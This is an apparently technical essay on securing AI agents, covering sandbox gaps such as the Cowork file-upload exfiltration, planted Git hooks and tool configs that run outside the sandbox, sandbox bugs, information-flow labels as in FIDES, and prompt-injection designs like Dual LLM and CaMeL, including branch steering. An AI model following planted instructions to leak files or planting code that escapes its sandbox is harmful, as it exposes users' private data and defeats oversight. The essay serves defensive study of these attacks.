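A sandbox can enforce every limit in its configuration and still let private data out or let a stranger's code run on the user's machine. The limits apply to sites, folders and programs, not to what a site does with a request, which program later opens a file, or whether a permitted upload contains private data.

### An approved site comes with all its functions

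Claude Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to sites on a list, which had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service. That address also accepts file uploads from anyone with an Anthropic account. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to a stranger's account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy checked where the upload was going but not whose account would receive it.

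Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but it now describes each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function available through that site. Hardy's capabilities were much narrower, since each one authorised the use of a single file.

To fix the leak, Anthropic put a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's token, so a request with someone else's key fails. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program.

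Keeping the user's credentials outside the sandbox would not have stopped this leak, because the upload didn't use them. A proxy therefore has to reject unfamiliar credentials as well as protect the user's own.

Anthropic's fix covers one site, and most lists of allowed sites include others that do more than the agent needs. A sample list from Cloudflare (2026), which runs sandboxes for developers, includes github.com and npmjs.org. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* allows every address under github.com. An agent may need these sites only to download code and packages, but both also let anyone with an account publish.

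A narrower rule has to check the request as well as the site's name. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that can check a request's path, method and headers before forwarding it or adding a credential. A company could use it to allow downloads from one repository and block everything else on the site. The firewall first has to decrypt the traffic. Cloudflare does this by creating a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, so programs inside accept the proxy as the real site.

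Somebody then has to work out which requests each tool makes, and revise the rules when the service changes. Private data can still leak under a rule that permits only downloads, because the web address in a request can contain that data. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires web fetches to come from its cache, so the agent can read a page without sending a live request to the site.

### Files that run outside the sandbox later

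A sandbox limits programs while they run, but not the files they leave behind. An ordinary file isn't marked as having come from a sandboxed program. If a program outside the sandbox later runs the file, the code runs with that program's rights, which are often all of the user's.

If the sandbox lets an agent write anywhere in the project, the agent can add a Git hook, a script that Git runs at set points such as before a commit. The hook then runs outside the sandbox when the user next commits from an ordinary terminal. Editor settings pose a similar risk because they can determine which programs the editor starts when someone opens the project. In both cases, the user may not realise that a routine action has run new code.

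| File the agent might change | What may use it outside the sandbox | Example of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks and configuration | Git, during routine operations | Claude Code and Codex block changes |
| Editor settings, such as `.devcontainer` | The user's editor | OpenAI's sample profile makes the folder read-only |
| `.mcp.json`, a list of tool servers | Claude Code, which starts local servers with the user's full access | Anthropic's separate sandbox package blocks changes |
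| The project's code and tests | The user, or an automatic build | None, because the agent's job is to write them |

Anthropic also tells users of the separate package to install it outside any folder the agent can write to. Otherwise, the agent could presumably alter the program that enforces its limits.

These protections depend on someone listing the right files, and the lists have had gaps. In July 2026, Pillar Security reported seven flaws across Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The flaws mainly involved files that trusted software outside the sandbox later used. Cursor and OpenAI issued fixes, while Google rated its two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them.

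Google's rating is open to question. The flaws require a developer to trust a malicious repository, but Pillar replies that this is an everyday risk with coding agents. Pillar seems right, since developers often open a stranger's project before reading much of it.

Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that Pillar attributes the problem to misplaced trust rather than a classic sandbox escape. Pillar also argues that an agent was never sandboxed if it can write what other systems will later read. By that standard, no useful coding agent could be sandboxed, because people ask it for code they intend to run. The sandbox still keeps the agent away from the user's keys while it works and lets the user inspect the changes before running them.

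No list of protected files can cover the last row of the table. If the agent writes a test and the user runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the test runs with the user's full rights. The user can guard against this by running the project's code in a sandbox too, or by reading the changes first. Receiving the work as a pull request helps a little, because Git doesn't include hooks in a commit. A commit can still include editor settings, so a reviewer should read those as carefully as the code.

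Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, even for changes to protected folders such as `.git`. Anthropic advises using it only in a container or virtual machine, but if the container shares the project folder with the user's computer, the changes also appear on that computer.

A saved file can also affect the agent itself. Agents increasingly keep notes and standing instructions in files between sessions, and if an injected instruction gets into one of these files, the agent reads it again every time it starts. Anthropic expects that products will need to scan these files at the start of each session.

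### The same connection before and after a private file

A fixed network policy has the same weakness as a permission rule that matches only a command's text, because neither accounts for what the agent has already read. If a company lets an agent post status reports to GitHub, the connection is safe until the agent opens the private inventory. The policy still permits the connection afterwards, when the agent could use it to leak the inventory.

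The more detailed checks on requests don't help here, because the agent may be posting to the correct repository with the correct token even when the report contains a table copied from the inventory.

An approval that outlasts one command causes the same problem. If a user of Claude Code's Manual mode approves a site while the agent is reading public documentation, they may not get another prompt for that site after the agent has opened a customer database.

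Some sandboxes let developers change the network policy during a run. Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service for running untrusted code, has unrestricted internet access by default. Vercel suggests blocking all outgoing traffic, including DNS lookups, when an agent works on private data. It also describes a sequence in which a developer allows full access while the sandbox installs packages, blocks it before untrusted code runs, and restores it to send out results after the user approves.

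This works well when the developer knows which stage will involve private data. However, the developer's program controls when the policy changes, and the firewall has no record of what the agent has read. An agent that chooses its own files may open a private one while the network is still available. Reopening the network is also risky because the sandbox may hold private data by then. Meta's one-way switch would prevent reopening, whereas Vercel's sequence depends on the user's approval.

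In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer can take into account that the agent has opened the inventory, but it sometimes misses dangerous actions. A fixed rule could make the distinction only if the system tracked where the private data had gone.

### Defects in the sandbox itself

In the cases so far, the harm would occur even if the sandbox enforced its settings correctly. A sandbox has a defect when it fails to enforce a limit the user has set.

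GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that Anthropic's sandbox package did not properly enforce its network limits when the user's policy listed no allowed sites. An empty list should have been the strictest setting, but it could let programs connect to the network. Version 0.0.16 fixed the error.

In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that the security start-up AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to unapproved sites. According to AIR, Vercel needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw.

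AIR's finding doesn't fit neatly into either category. AIR calls the flaw a vulnerability in the sandbox, but also says that the sandbox never connected directly to an unapproved server. In that respect, the flaw resembles the Cowork leak, where the filter permitted a connection to an approved service but didn't control what the service did next. If the flaw depends partly on how other companies' servers behave, it may be hard to fix by patching the sandbox alone, which would explain Vercel's delay.

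### Whether the mature layers held

Anthropic concluded that established components held up while its custom software failed. Its main evidence is the proxy in the Cowork leak. The defect in its sandbox package fits the same pattern, as do the flaws that let a repository's code run before the user had agreed to trust it.

The Cowork leak is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests. The proxy applied its rule correctly, but checking only each request's destination was a mistake. An established proxy with the same list of sites would have let the same upload through. Anthropic responded with another custom proxy, and it probably had little choice, since an off-the-shelf product would not include a check for Cowork's session tokens.

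The leak also didn't test the hypervisor, because the data left through a permitted connection and an attacker had no need to break out of the virtual machine. Vercel says of agents in general that "they only need one network path the security model failed to account for". A layer can have no known breaches because attackers had an easier route. Anthropic doesn't report how many people tried to break each layer or how long they spent trying. Someone who found a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor might also report it to those companies instead of Anthropic.

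Paying people to attack the isolation directly is more informative. Vercel did this in a two-week competition in 2026. The Stack reports that Vercel offered a share of $1 million to anyone who could escape from a virtual machine to the host or defeat the firewall.

The competition uncovered a serious flaw in one of the most mature components available, the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) explains that the error was in networking code that runs on the host computer, not in Vercel's own software or the virtual machine's. Code inside a virtual machine could read some of the host's memory, and Vercel confirmed that this worked against its live service. In a laboratory copy of the system, the researcher also gained full control of the host.

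Vercel said no report in the competition showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and nobody has reported a real attack using the flaw. The kernel's maintainers have accepted a fix.

PwnEscape, which became public after Anthropic published its account, is evidence against treating mature layers as dependable in general. Anthropic trusts these layers partly because skilled attackers have tested them for years, but the researcher who found PwnEscape used GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine. If AI models can find flaws that years of human scrutiny missed, a layer's age is less reassuring than it used to be. PwnEscape doesn't show that the account was wrong about Anthropic's own products, because the flaw affected Linux hosts and Cowork's local virtual machine runs on macOS and Windows.

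Anthropic's record still shows that private files could leave a released product while the virtual machine remained intact, which is good reason for other developers to review their own proxies and start-up code early. But a handful of incidents at one company can't establish how often either kind of layer fails, or that a custom component is riskier than an established one facing the same attacks.

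## What does tracking the flow of information add, and what can it guarantee?

Information-flow control can take into account what the agent has already read, which a fixed network policy can't. It does this by labeling each piece of data. Anything derived from the data inherits the label, and the system checks the label before the data reaches a sink.

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) pointed out that most protection systems controlled who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards. Denning's model separates the right to read information from the right to pass it on.

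### Labels and how they combine

The model needs an ordering of labels. A ⊑ B means that data with label A may flow to a place with label B. For confidentiality, the simplest ordering is public ⊑ secret, so public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one. For integrity, it is trusted ⊑ untrusted, so a trusted instruction may go into an untrusted document, but a stranger's text may not go where the system expects only trusted text. In both cases, data can only move towards the more restrictive label.

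The ordering must be transitive. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, since two permitted copies would move it there anyway. Denning shows that if each operation respects such an ordering, every sequence of operations does too. Permission rules lack this property, so the inventory could leak through a copy and an upload that each looked acceptable.

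The model also needs a way to combine labels, called the join and written ⊔. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Secret ⊔ public is secret, and trusted ⊔ untrusted is untrusted. A set of labels with this kind of ordering and join is called a lattice. (Strictly, a lattice also has a matching operation in the other direction, which agents don't need.)

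Two levels of secrecy are too few for an office, where most documents are private but to different people. A label can instead list the permitted readers. Suppose A, B and C may read a budget, while B, C and D may read a staffing plan, and an agent writes a memo that draws on both. A must not see the memo because it could reveal the staffing plan, and D must not see it because it could reveal the budget. That leaves B and C:

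{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The join of two reader lists is their intersection, so a shorter list is a more restrictive label. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written the data, and the join of two such lists is their union. If A, B and C could have edited the budget and B, C and D could have edited the staffing plan, any of the four could have influenced a memo that draws on both.

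### Two rules for an agent

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this theory to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and FIDES can check two basic rules before a tool call:

- **Trusted influence:** the agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the choice of action and its details is trusted.
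- **Permitted readers:** the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

Any text in a language model's context may affect its output, so it is hard to establish what influenced an action. FIDES therefore cautiously assumes that all of the text did. It gives the output the context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far. If the model reads a stranger's web page, its next request counts as untrusted even if the page had no effect on it. Denning's model treats ordinary calculations the same way, since the label of a result depends on the inputs and not on what the calculation does with them.

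The permitted-readers rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't stop it. A misled agent can still send messages, though only to people already entitled to the contents. The trusted-influence rule keeps strangers from steering the agent, but on its own it lets an agent that has read nothing untrusted send private data to anyone.

### When either rule is enough

Enforcing both rules would block a lot of ordinary work. For example, a user may want to send a private contract to a new lawyer who isn't yet on the contract's list of readers. Deliberately releasing data like this is called declassification. Kim and colleagues describe a weaker policy that lets the agent send data if doing so satisfies at least one of the rules.

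| Context | Are all recipients permitted readers? | If both rules must hold | If either rule is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Send | Send |
| Trusted | No | Block | Send |
| Untrusted | Yes | Block | Send |
| Untrusted | No | Block | Block |

The weaker policy provides robust declassification, which means that private data can reach someone who isn't on the list only when no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it. The agent can therefore send the contract to the lawyer, but a stranger can't obtain private data by planting an instruction in a web page.

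Costa and colleagues defend this policy by arguing that a release in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional", although they also note that language models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls when all the data is trusted. The assumption is sound for attacks but weak when the model itself makes a mistake. In the near miss at Anthropic, for example, the weaker policy would have let Claude publish the internal report if that session had read nothing untrusted. The permitted-readers rule would have blocked the release, whatever the cause.

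A company that worries mainly about accidents should therefore enforce the permitted-readers rule every time and have a person confirm each exception. This brings back some approval prompts, but each concerns a named recipient who isn't on the permitted list, which is easier to judge than a shell command.

### One email task, step by step

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. Suppose the company trusts email from colleagues but not from outsiders, and only an email's sender and recipients may read it. The agent reads three emails, one at a time.

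| What enters the context | Its own label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| A colleague's email to the user and the manager | Trusted; colleague, user, manager | Trusted; colleague, user, manager |
| The same colleague's email to the user, the manager and an accountant | Trusted; colleague, user, manager, accountant | Trusted; colleague, user, manager |
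| A supplier's email to the user and the manager | Untrusted; supplier, user, manager | Untrusted; user, manager |

The agent now asks to send the summary to the manager, who is still a permitted reader. The weaker policy allows it. The strict policy blocks it because the supplier's email has made the context untrusted, even though the user asked for this message.

If the supplier's email contained a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, both policies would block the attempt, because the context is untrusted and the stranger isn't on the list. The system doesn't have to recognise the instruction as an attack. Even the supplier couldn't receive the summary, because the supplier had no right to read the colleague's emails.

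The result depends on details that a user would hardly notice. A summary sent after the first two emails would have satisfied both policies. If the supplier had written to the user alone, the manager would no longer have been on the list, and even the weaker policy would have blocked the summary.

### Why the agent runs out of permitted actions

The join can make a context label more restrictive but never less. With two levels of integrity and two of confidentiality, the label can change at most twice before it reaches untrusted and secret. With lists of readers, each new document can only remove names. An agent reads with its user's rights, so the user presumably stays on every list, but over a long session the list tends to shrink to the user alone. Under the strict policy, the agent can then read more and reply to the user, but do little else.

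Denning describes earlier systems that worked the same way. One of them, ADEPT, gave each running program the combined label of every file it had opened. Other systems gave a program a fixed clearance, so it could read only data at or below that level and write only at or above it. A fixed clearance has the same drawback as a fixed sandbox, because an agent that may open the inventory can never post publicly, even before opening it. With a growing label, the agent can post until then. Meta's one-way switch, which removes external communication before the agent opens internal systems, is a simple version of a growing label.

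But a growing label also restricts the agent after harmless reading. If the agent opens one web page at the start of a session, even just to check a date, everything after it is treated as untrusted. Starting a new session clears the label, but this is safe only if anything carried over from the old session keeps its label, so files need labels too. FIDES slows the label's growth by keeping restricted data out of the model's context where it can.

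### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

The two rules describe what the system checks. A guarantee also needs a definition of what it means for nothing to leak, and the classic one comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if its commands have no effect on what the other group can see. To test this, take any sequence of commands *w*, delete all the commands from group G to get *p*(*w*), and compare what a user *u* outside the group sees:

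output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *p*(*w*)

If this holds for every sequence and every such user, G doesn't interfere with those users. A common modern version, also called noninterference, concerns data instead of commands. If two runs start with the same public data and differ only in their secrets, an outsider must see the same thing in both.

Noninterference is a very strong requirement. An agent that checks private stock levels and orders parts only when they run low violates it, because the supplier can infer the stock level from the order. Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing noninterference would effectively ban an agent from using any tool that may write public data after it has used one that may read secret data.

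Taint tracking follows labels on data as a running program copies the data or calculates with it. It ignores what someone could infer from the program's choices. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, proposes explicit secrecy as the definition of what taint tracking achieves. A run satisfies it if repeating the operations the run performed, without the decisions that led to them, gives the same public results when only the secrets change. In symbols, let *g* be the combined effect of those operations on stored data. If the stores *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same public contents, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must too.

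Two tiny programs, adapted from Schoepe and colleagues, show how the definitions differ.

| Program | What an outsider sees | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the secret is 0, print 1; otherwise print 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the secret | Fails | Holds |
| If the secret is 0, print the secret; otherwise print 0 | Always 0 | Holds | Fails |

The program in the top row leaks through a choice, which explicit secrecy permits. The other program leaks nothing, but a taint tracker would reject it because it prints the secret directly in one case. So explicit secrecy isn't strictly weaker than noninterference, since each accepts a program that the other rejects. But it is weaker in the respect that matters most for agents, because it permits leaks through the agent's decisions.

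### What the FIDES paper proves

Costa and colleagues say that FIDES, their agent loop with label checks before each tool call, can enforce explicit secrecy. They define the property for a mathematical model of the loop and prove one lemma, that the effect *g* extracted from a run matches what the run did to the stored data. They don't write out a proof that every run that passes the label checks satisfies explicit secrecy. Schoepe and colleagues prove results of that kind for simplified versions of several existing taint trackers, which makes the claim for FIDES plausible.

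It also depends on several assumptions:

- The model is deterministic, so the same context always produces the same output. Deployed models usually involve some randomness.
- The user's messages, the system's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model itself are trustworthy.
- The labels are correct, and the system knows which stored data each tool may read and write. That is realistic for a tool that sends email, but much less so for a shell command.
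- The attacker can observe changes to public data, but the guarantee doesn't cover what they could infer from the order of tool calls, their timing or the size of network messages.

The formal definition can also miss leaks. It counts only what tools store as data, and treats the conversation as part of the program's control. Suppose the agent reads the private inventory into the conversation and the model copies it into a public post. The test for leaks repeats the run's operations with a different inventory but keeps the text of the post fixed. The public result is therefore the same, and the run passes even though the post revealed the inventory.

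FIDES would block that post under the permitted-readers rule, because the text would carry the inventory's label. In this case the mechanism gives more protection than the stated guarantee. Schoepe and colleagues suggest counting as data every part of a system that directly holds secrets, which for an agent should include the conversation. A definition along those lines would fit FIDES better.

### Why watching one run is not enough

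Some rules concern a single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of forbidding a system to write to the network after it reads a file. A monitor can enforce this rule by recording the first read and blocking every later network write.

Noninterference, by contrast, compares runs. Suppose an agent reads a private calendar and then posts that a meeting is on Thursday. Whether the post reveals anything depends on what the agent would have posted if the calendar had been different, which the record of this run doesn't include. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

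Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, identified exactly which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a system run. According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a monitor can enforce only safety properties, whose violations can be established from the events so far. It gives several examples of unenforceable policies, including one that forbids a value from being correlated with another.

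A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all public posts after the agent reads anything secret. This stops the Thursday post whether or not it came from the calendar. Labels work in much the same way. They block some actions needlessly so that the system has a rule it can check as it runs.

Even then, labels can miss a leak if they change only when the program sets a value. Denning gives an example from J. S. Fenton. A program starts with a secret that is true or false and two public flags, *b* and *c*, both set to false. If the secret is false, the program sets *c* to true. Then, if *c* is still false, it sets *b* to true.

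| Secret | Flag *c* at the end | Flag *b* at the end |
|---|---|---|
| True | False, public | True, public |
| False | True, secret | False, public |

Flag *b* always ends up equal to the secret, but it is labeled public. When the secret is true, the program doesn't write to *c*, so *c* keeps its label even though its unchanged value reveals the secret.

Denning's solution is to analyse the program before it runs and raise the label of *c* whether or not the assignment runs. This works because the program's text contains both branches. An agent that chooses each step as it goes has no such text, so there is no complete list of what it might have done instead.

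### Wrong labels

All these guarantees assume that the labels are right. FIDES can infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but Costa and colleagues note that people may have shared the email more widely. A label that is too strict in this way blocks harmless messages, and the user will probably notice. If a label is too permissive, the agent can leak data while passing every check, so nobody gets a warning.

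Whether data can be trusted is harder to infer than who may read it. A colleague's email may quote a stranger, or come from someone who has taken over the colleague's account. Any system that labels data by its author depends on authenticating users, which Goguen and Meseguer leave outside their theory.

Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it. This would reduce needless blocking, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy, and they warn against relying too much on such classifiers.

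Labels can also be wrong for a combination of documents even when they are right for each one. Under Denning's rules, if a person may receive data with label A and data with label B, they may also receive anything labelled A ⊔ B. Someone entitled to a list of names and a list of salaries is therefore entitled to a table that matches them, even if the company considers only the match sensitive. This problem is known as aggregation, and Goguen and Meseguer also exclude it. It probably matters more with agents, which are good at piecing together facts from many documents. The company can give the matched table a stricter label only if someone anticipates the match.

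### Leaks through choices and timing

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use someone else's program without the program sending its owner the customer's data. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could encode data in its bill, or vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called the second kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

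An agent's choices can leak data in a similar way. In the demonstration against Claude's chat product, Claude revealed personal details through the links it chose on a stranger's page. Explicit secrecy alone doesn't rule this out. A context label would probably have stopped it, because an address chosen after the model read private data would carry that data's label, and the stranger wasn't a permitted reader.

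Other signals are harder to label. An outsider may notice how long the agent takes between two requests, or that its requests suddenly stop. Denning observed that a program could leak a secret by deliberately breaking the rules, if the program's owner could later read the record of blocked operations.

Lampson's full solution is to make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern that the customer specifies in advance, for instance by slowing the program down. The less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the amount. A choice among *k* options reveals at most log₂ *k* bits, so one yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Ten choices among eight options each could reveal 30 bits, enough to single out one of about a billion possibilities. Limiting what each choice can reveal is therefore of little use without also limiting the number of choices.

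### Harm that breaks no flow rule

In the email task, the supplier's message might persuade the model to write that the project is on schedule when it is late. The weaker policy still allows the summary to be sent, because the manager is permitted to read it. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email makes the model produce an empty summary. In counting successful attacks in their tests, they excluded attacks that only altered text without changing the agent's actions or breaking confidentiality.

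That is a fair way to test a system that controls flows, but a manager who relies on the false summary has still been misled. Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for such cases, which requires both the decision to send a message and its text to be trusted. The agent could then no longer send summaries of outside email.

Labels also can't correct bad judgement. If a user asks an agent to clean up old branches and it deletes a colleague's current work, nothing untrusted influenced the deletion and no private data went to anyone, so both rules allow it.

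## How can an agent use untrusted text without being steered by it?

A context label becomes more restrictive because the model that chooses the agent's actions also reads everything the agent fetches. Several designs avoid this by splitting the work between two models. The planner, which chooses the actions, never reads untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the text, and the planner refers to it by name.

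### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed pairing a planner, which has tools and takes instructions from the user, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A conventional program called the controller passes material between them. Willison gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of the latest email:

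1. The planner requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it can't make the planner call a tool, because the planner reads neither the email nor the summary. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

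Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to target the user, for instance by persuading them to paste private data into a stranger's website.

Another weakness of the pattern is that an attacker can change the values passed to tools. Suppose the planner has the quarantined model find an address in an email and then sends a document to that address. An attacker who can alter the email can supply a different address and receive the document, even though the planner calls only the tools in its plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis of such designs, confirms that injected text can't add a tool call but can falsify the values the plan uses. In one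 of its examples, the quarantined model copies notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

### Fixing the plan before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

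| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted text | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
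| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Change the values behind the names |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program in advance | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply, since this pattern targets hostile prompts, not documents |

For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, whose address is already in the plan. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message the boss receives.

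Map-reduce suits jobs that involve many separate documents. If an agent has to find this month's invoices, a separate quarantined model can read each file and return only yes or no. A malicious file can then only get itself counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by submitting a fake one.

Each pattern limits what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

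### CaMeL: a program with labels

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with information-flow control. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a planner writes a Python program that determines which tools run and in what order, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data but cannot change that order. The interpreter that runs the program labels every value.

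Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the organiser named in a conference invitation. The planner writes a four-step program from the request alone, before the agent opens the invitation.

| Step in the program | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|
| Read the invitation | Labels the text untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model find the organiser's address | Gives the address the same label as the invitation |
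| Read today's calendar | Labels the schedule as private to the user |
| Send the schedule to the address | Checks the labels of both values before the call |

A plain Dual LLM system would send the schedule to whatever address the quarantined model returned. In CaMeL, the interpreter can require the address to be trusted or its owner to be a permitted reader. The organiser's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter stops the call, even if the invitation is genuine. The user would then have to confirm the recipient, but at least the prompt would be about a specific address from a stranger's message.

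The labels must cover the program's choices as well as its data. Suppose a program sends one of two fixed replies, depending on whether an invitation mentions a fee. Both replies are trusted text, but the untrusted invitation determines which one is sent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that labels that follow only data are not enough for some programs. The same gap let Fenton's public flag reveal a secret. CaMeL could close this gap in the way Denning proposed, because the whole program exists before it runs.

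### FIDES: one step at a time

The planner in FIDES chooses one action, receives the result and then chooses again, like the planner in an ordinary agent. But FIDES first compares the label of each part of a result with the context label. It shows the planner any part that would leave the context label unchanged and stores the rest in variables. For a list of emails, the planner might see the senders, which a mail server can authenticate, but only variable names in place of the subjects and bodies.

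The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model process the contents and store the answer in a new variable. It can also inspect the variable, which reveals the contents to the planner but adds their label to the context.

Inspection does less damage if the answer has a fixed form. The planner can request a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and the software that runs the quarantined model then prevents it from producing anything else. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but it can't put a sentence of instructions into it. Costa and colleagues add the form to the label, in an order based on how much information each form can carry:

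yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can allow an action after the planner has seen an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but block the same action after the planner has seen untrusted free text.

### Two tasks compared

Costa and colleagues work through tasks that show where the designs differ. In one, the user asks the agent to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The sequence of actions is the same whatever the emails say:

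1. Read three emails. FIDES stores them in a variable.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable.
3. Send the second variable to the colleague.

The planner chooses the recipient and the actions without reading any untrusted text, so the decision to send is trusted even though the summary isn't.

In the other task, the user asks the agent to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner now has to know something about the emails to choose its next action:

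1. Read three emails into a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they include a meeting request, with only yes or no as possible answers.
3. Inspect the answer. If it is no, stop.
4. If it is yes, have the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. Create the event from that variable.

| Design | Summarise and send | Create an event if an email requests a meeting |
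|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, which reads everything | Completes it, but the emails can steer the agent | Completes it, but the emails can steer the agent |
| Hidden results, no quarantined model | Has to open the emails to summarise them | Has to open the emails to decide |
| Dual LLM, all answers hidden | Completes it | Can't find out whether to create the event |
| CaMeL | Completes it | Completes it if the program includes both outcomes in advance |
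| FIDES | Completes it | Completes it if the policy accepts an untrusted yes or no |

Willison's exception for fixed categories would let a Dual LLM system complete the second task too.

Some tasks don't work under any of these designs. If the user asks an agent to complete whatever is due in a to-do list, the list specifies the actions, so no planner can write them down beforehand or reduce them to a yes or no. FIDES can open the list, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks most of the actions.

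In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider this a basic fault in any defence that separates instructions from data. They argue that this separation interferes with behaviour that is appropriate in context and misses attacks that misrepresent the context. The to-do list supports the first point, because its owner wants the agent to follow it. But the difficulty comes partly from how the list is labelled. A list that only the user can edit could reasonably count as trusted, whereas one that colleagues and strangers can add to could not.

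### When planted text chooses the branch

Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. It can't contain an instruction, but an attacker who influences the answer can still select among actions that the planner has already prepared. In the meeting task, an attacker can cause an event to be created and choose its text. That is a minor nuisance on a calendar, but the same influence would be a serious problem if the "yes" branch paid an invoice.

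Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the problem is much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They adapted CaMeL so that its planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen, and the program then uses a quarantined model to check what the screen shows. Because these programs have to anticipate many situations, they averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with well-defined tools. Roughly half of the code was fallbacks that a given run never used.

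Every branch gives an attacker another choice to influence. In an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, misleading content on the screen makes the quarantined model report something false, so the program follows a legitimate branch for the wrong reason. For example, it may try to dismiss what looks like a cookie notice but open an advertiser's site instead. CaMeL's usual policies don't help much here, because a rule about clicking at some point on the screen lacks the clear meaning of a rule about sending email. The researchers tested cross-checks between the screen, the page's code and a second model, but describe any such defence as probabilistic.

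The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. A task counted as done if any of several attempts succeeded, so the agent would score lower with a single attempt.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has become the standard test for these designs. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that it has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Costa and colleagues used the 97 tasks with 36 attacker goals, in simulated versions of an office suite, a travel service, a bank and Slack. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and planted the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read.

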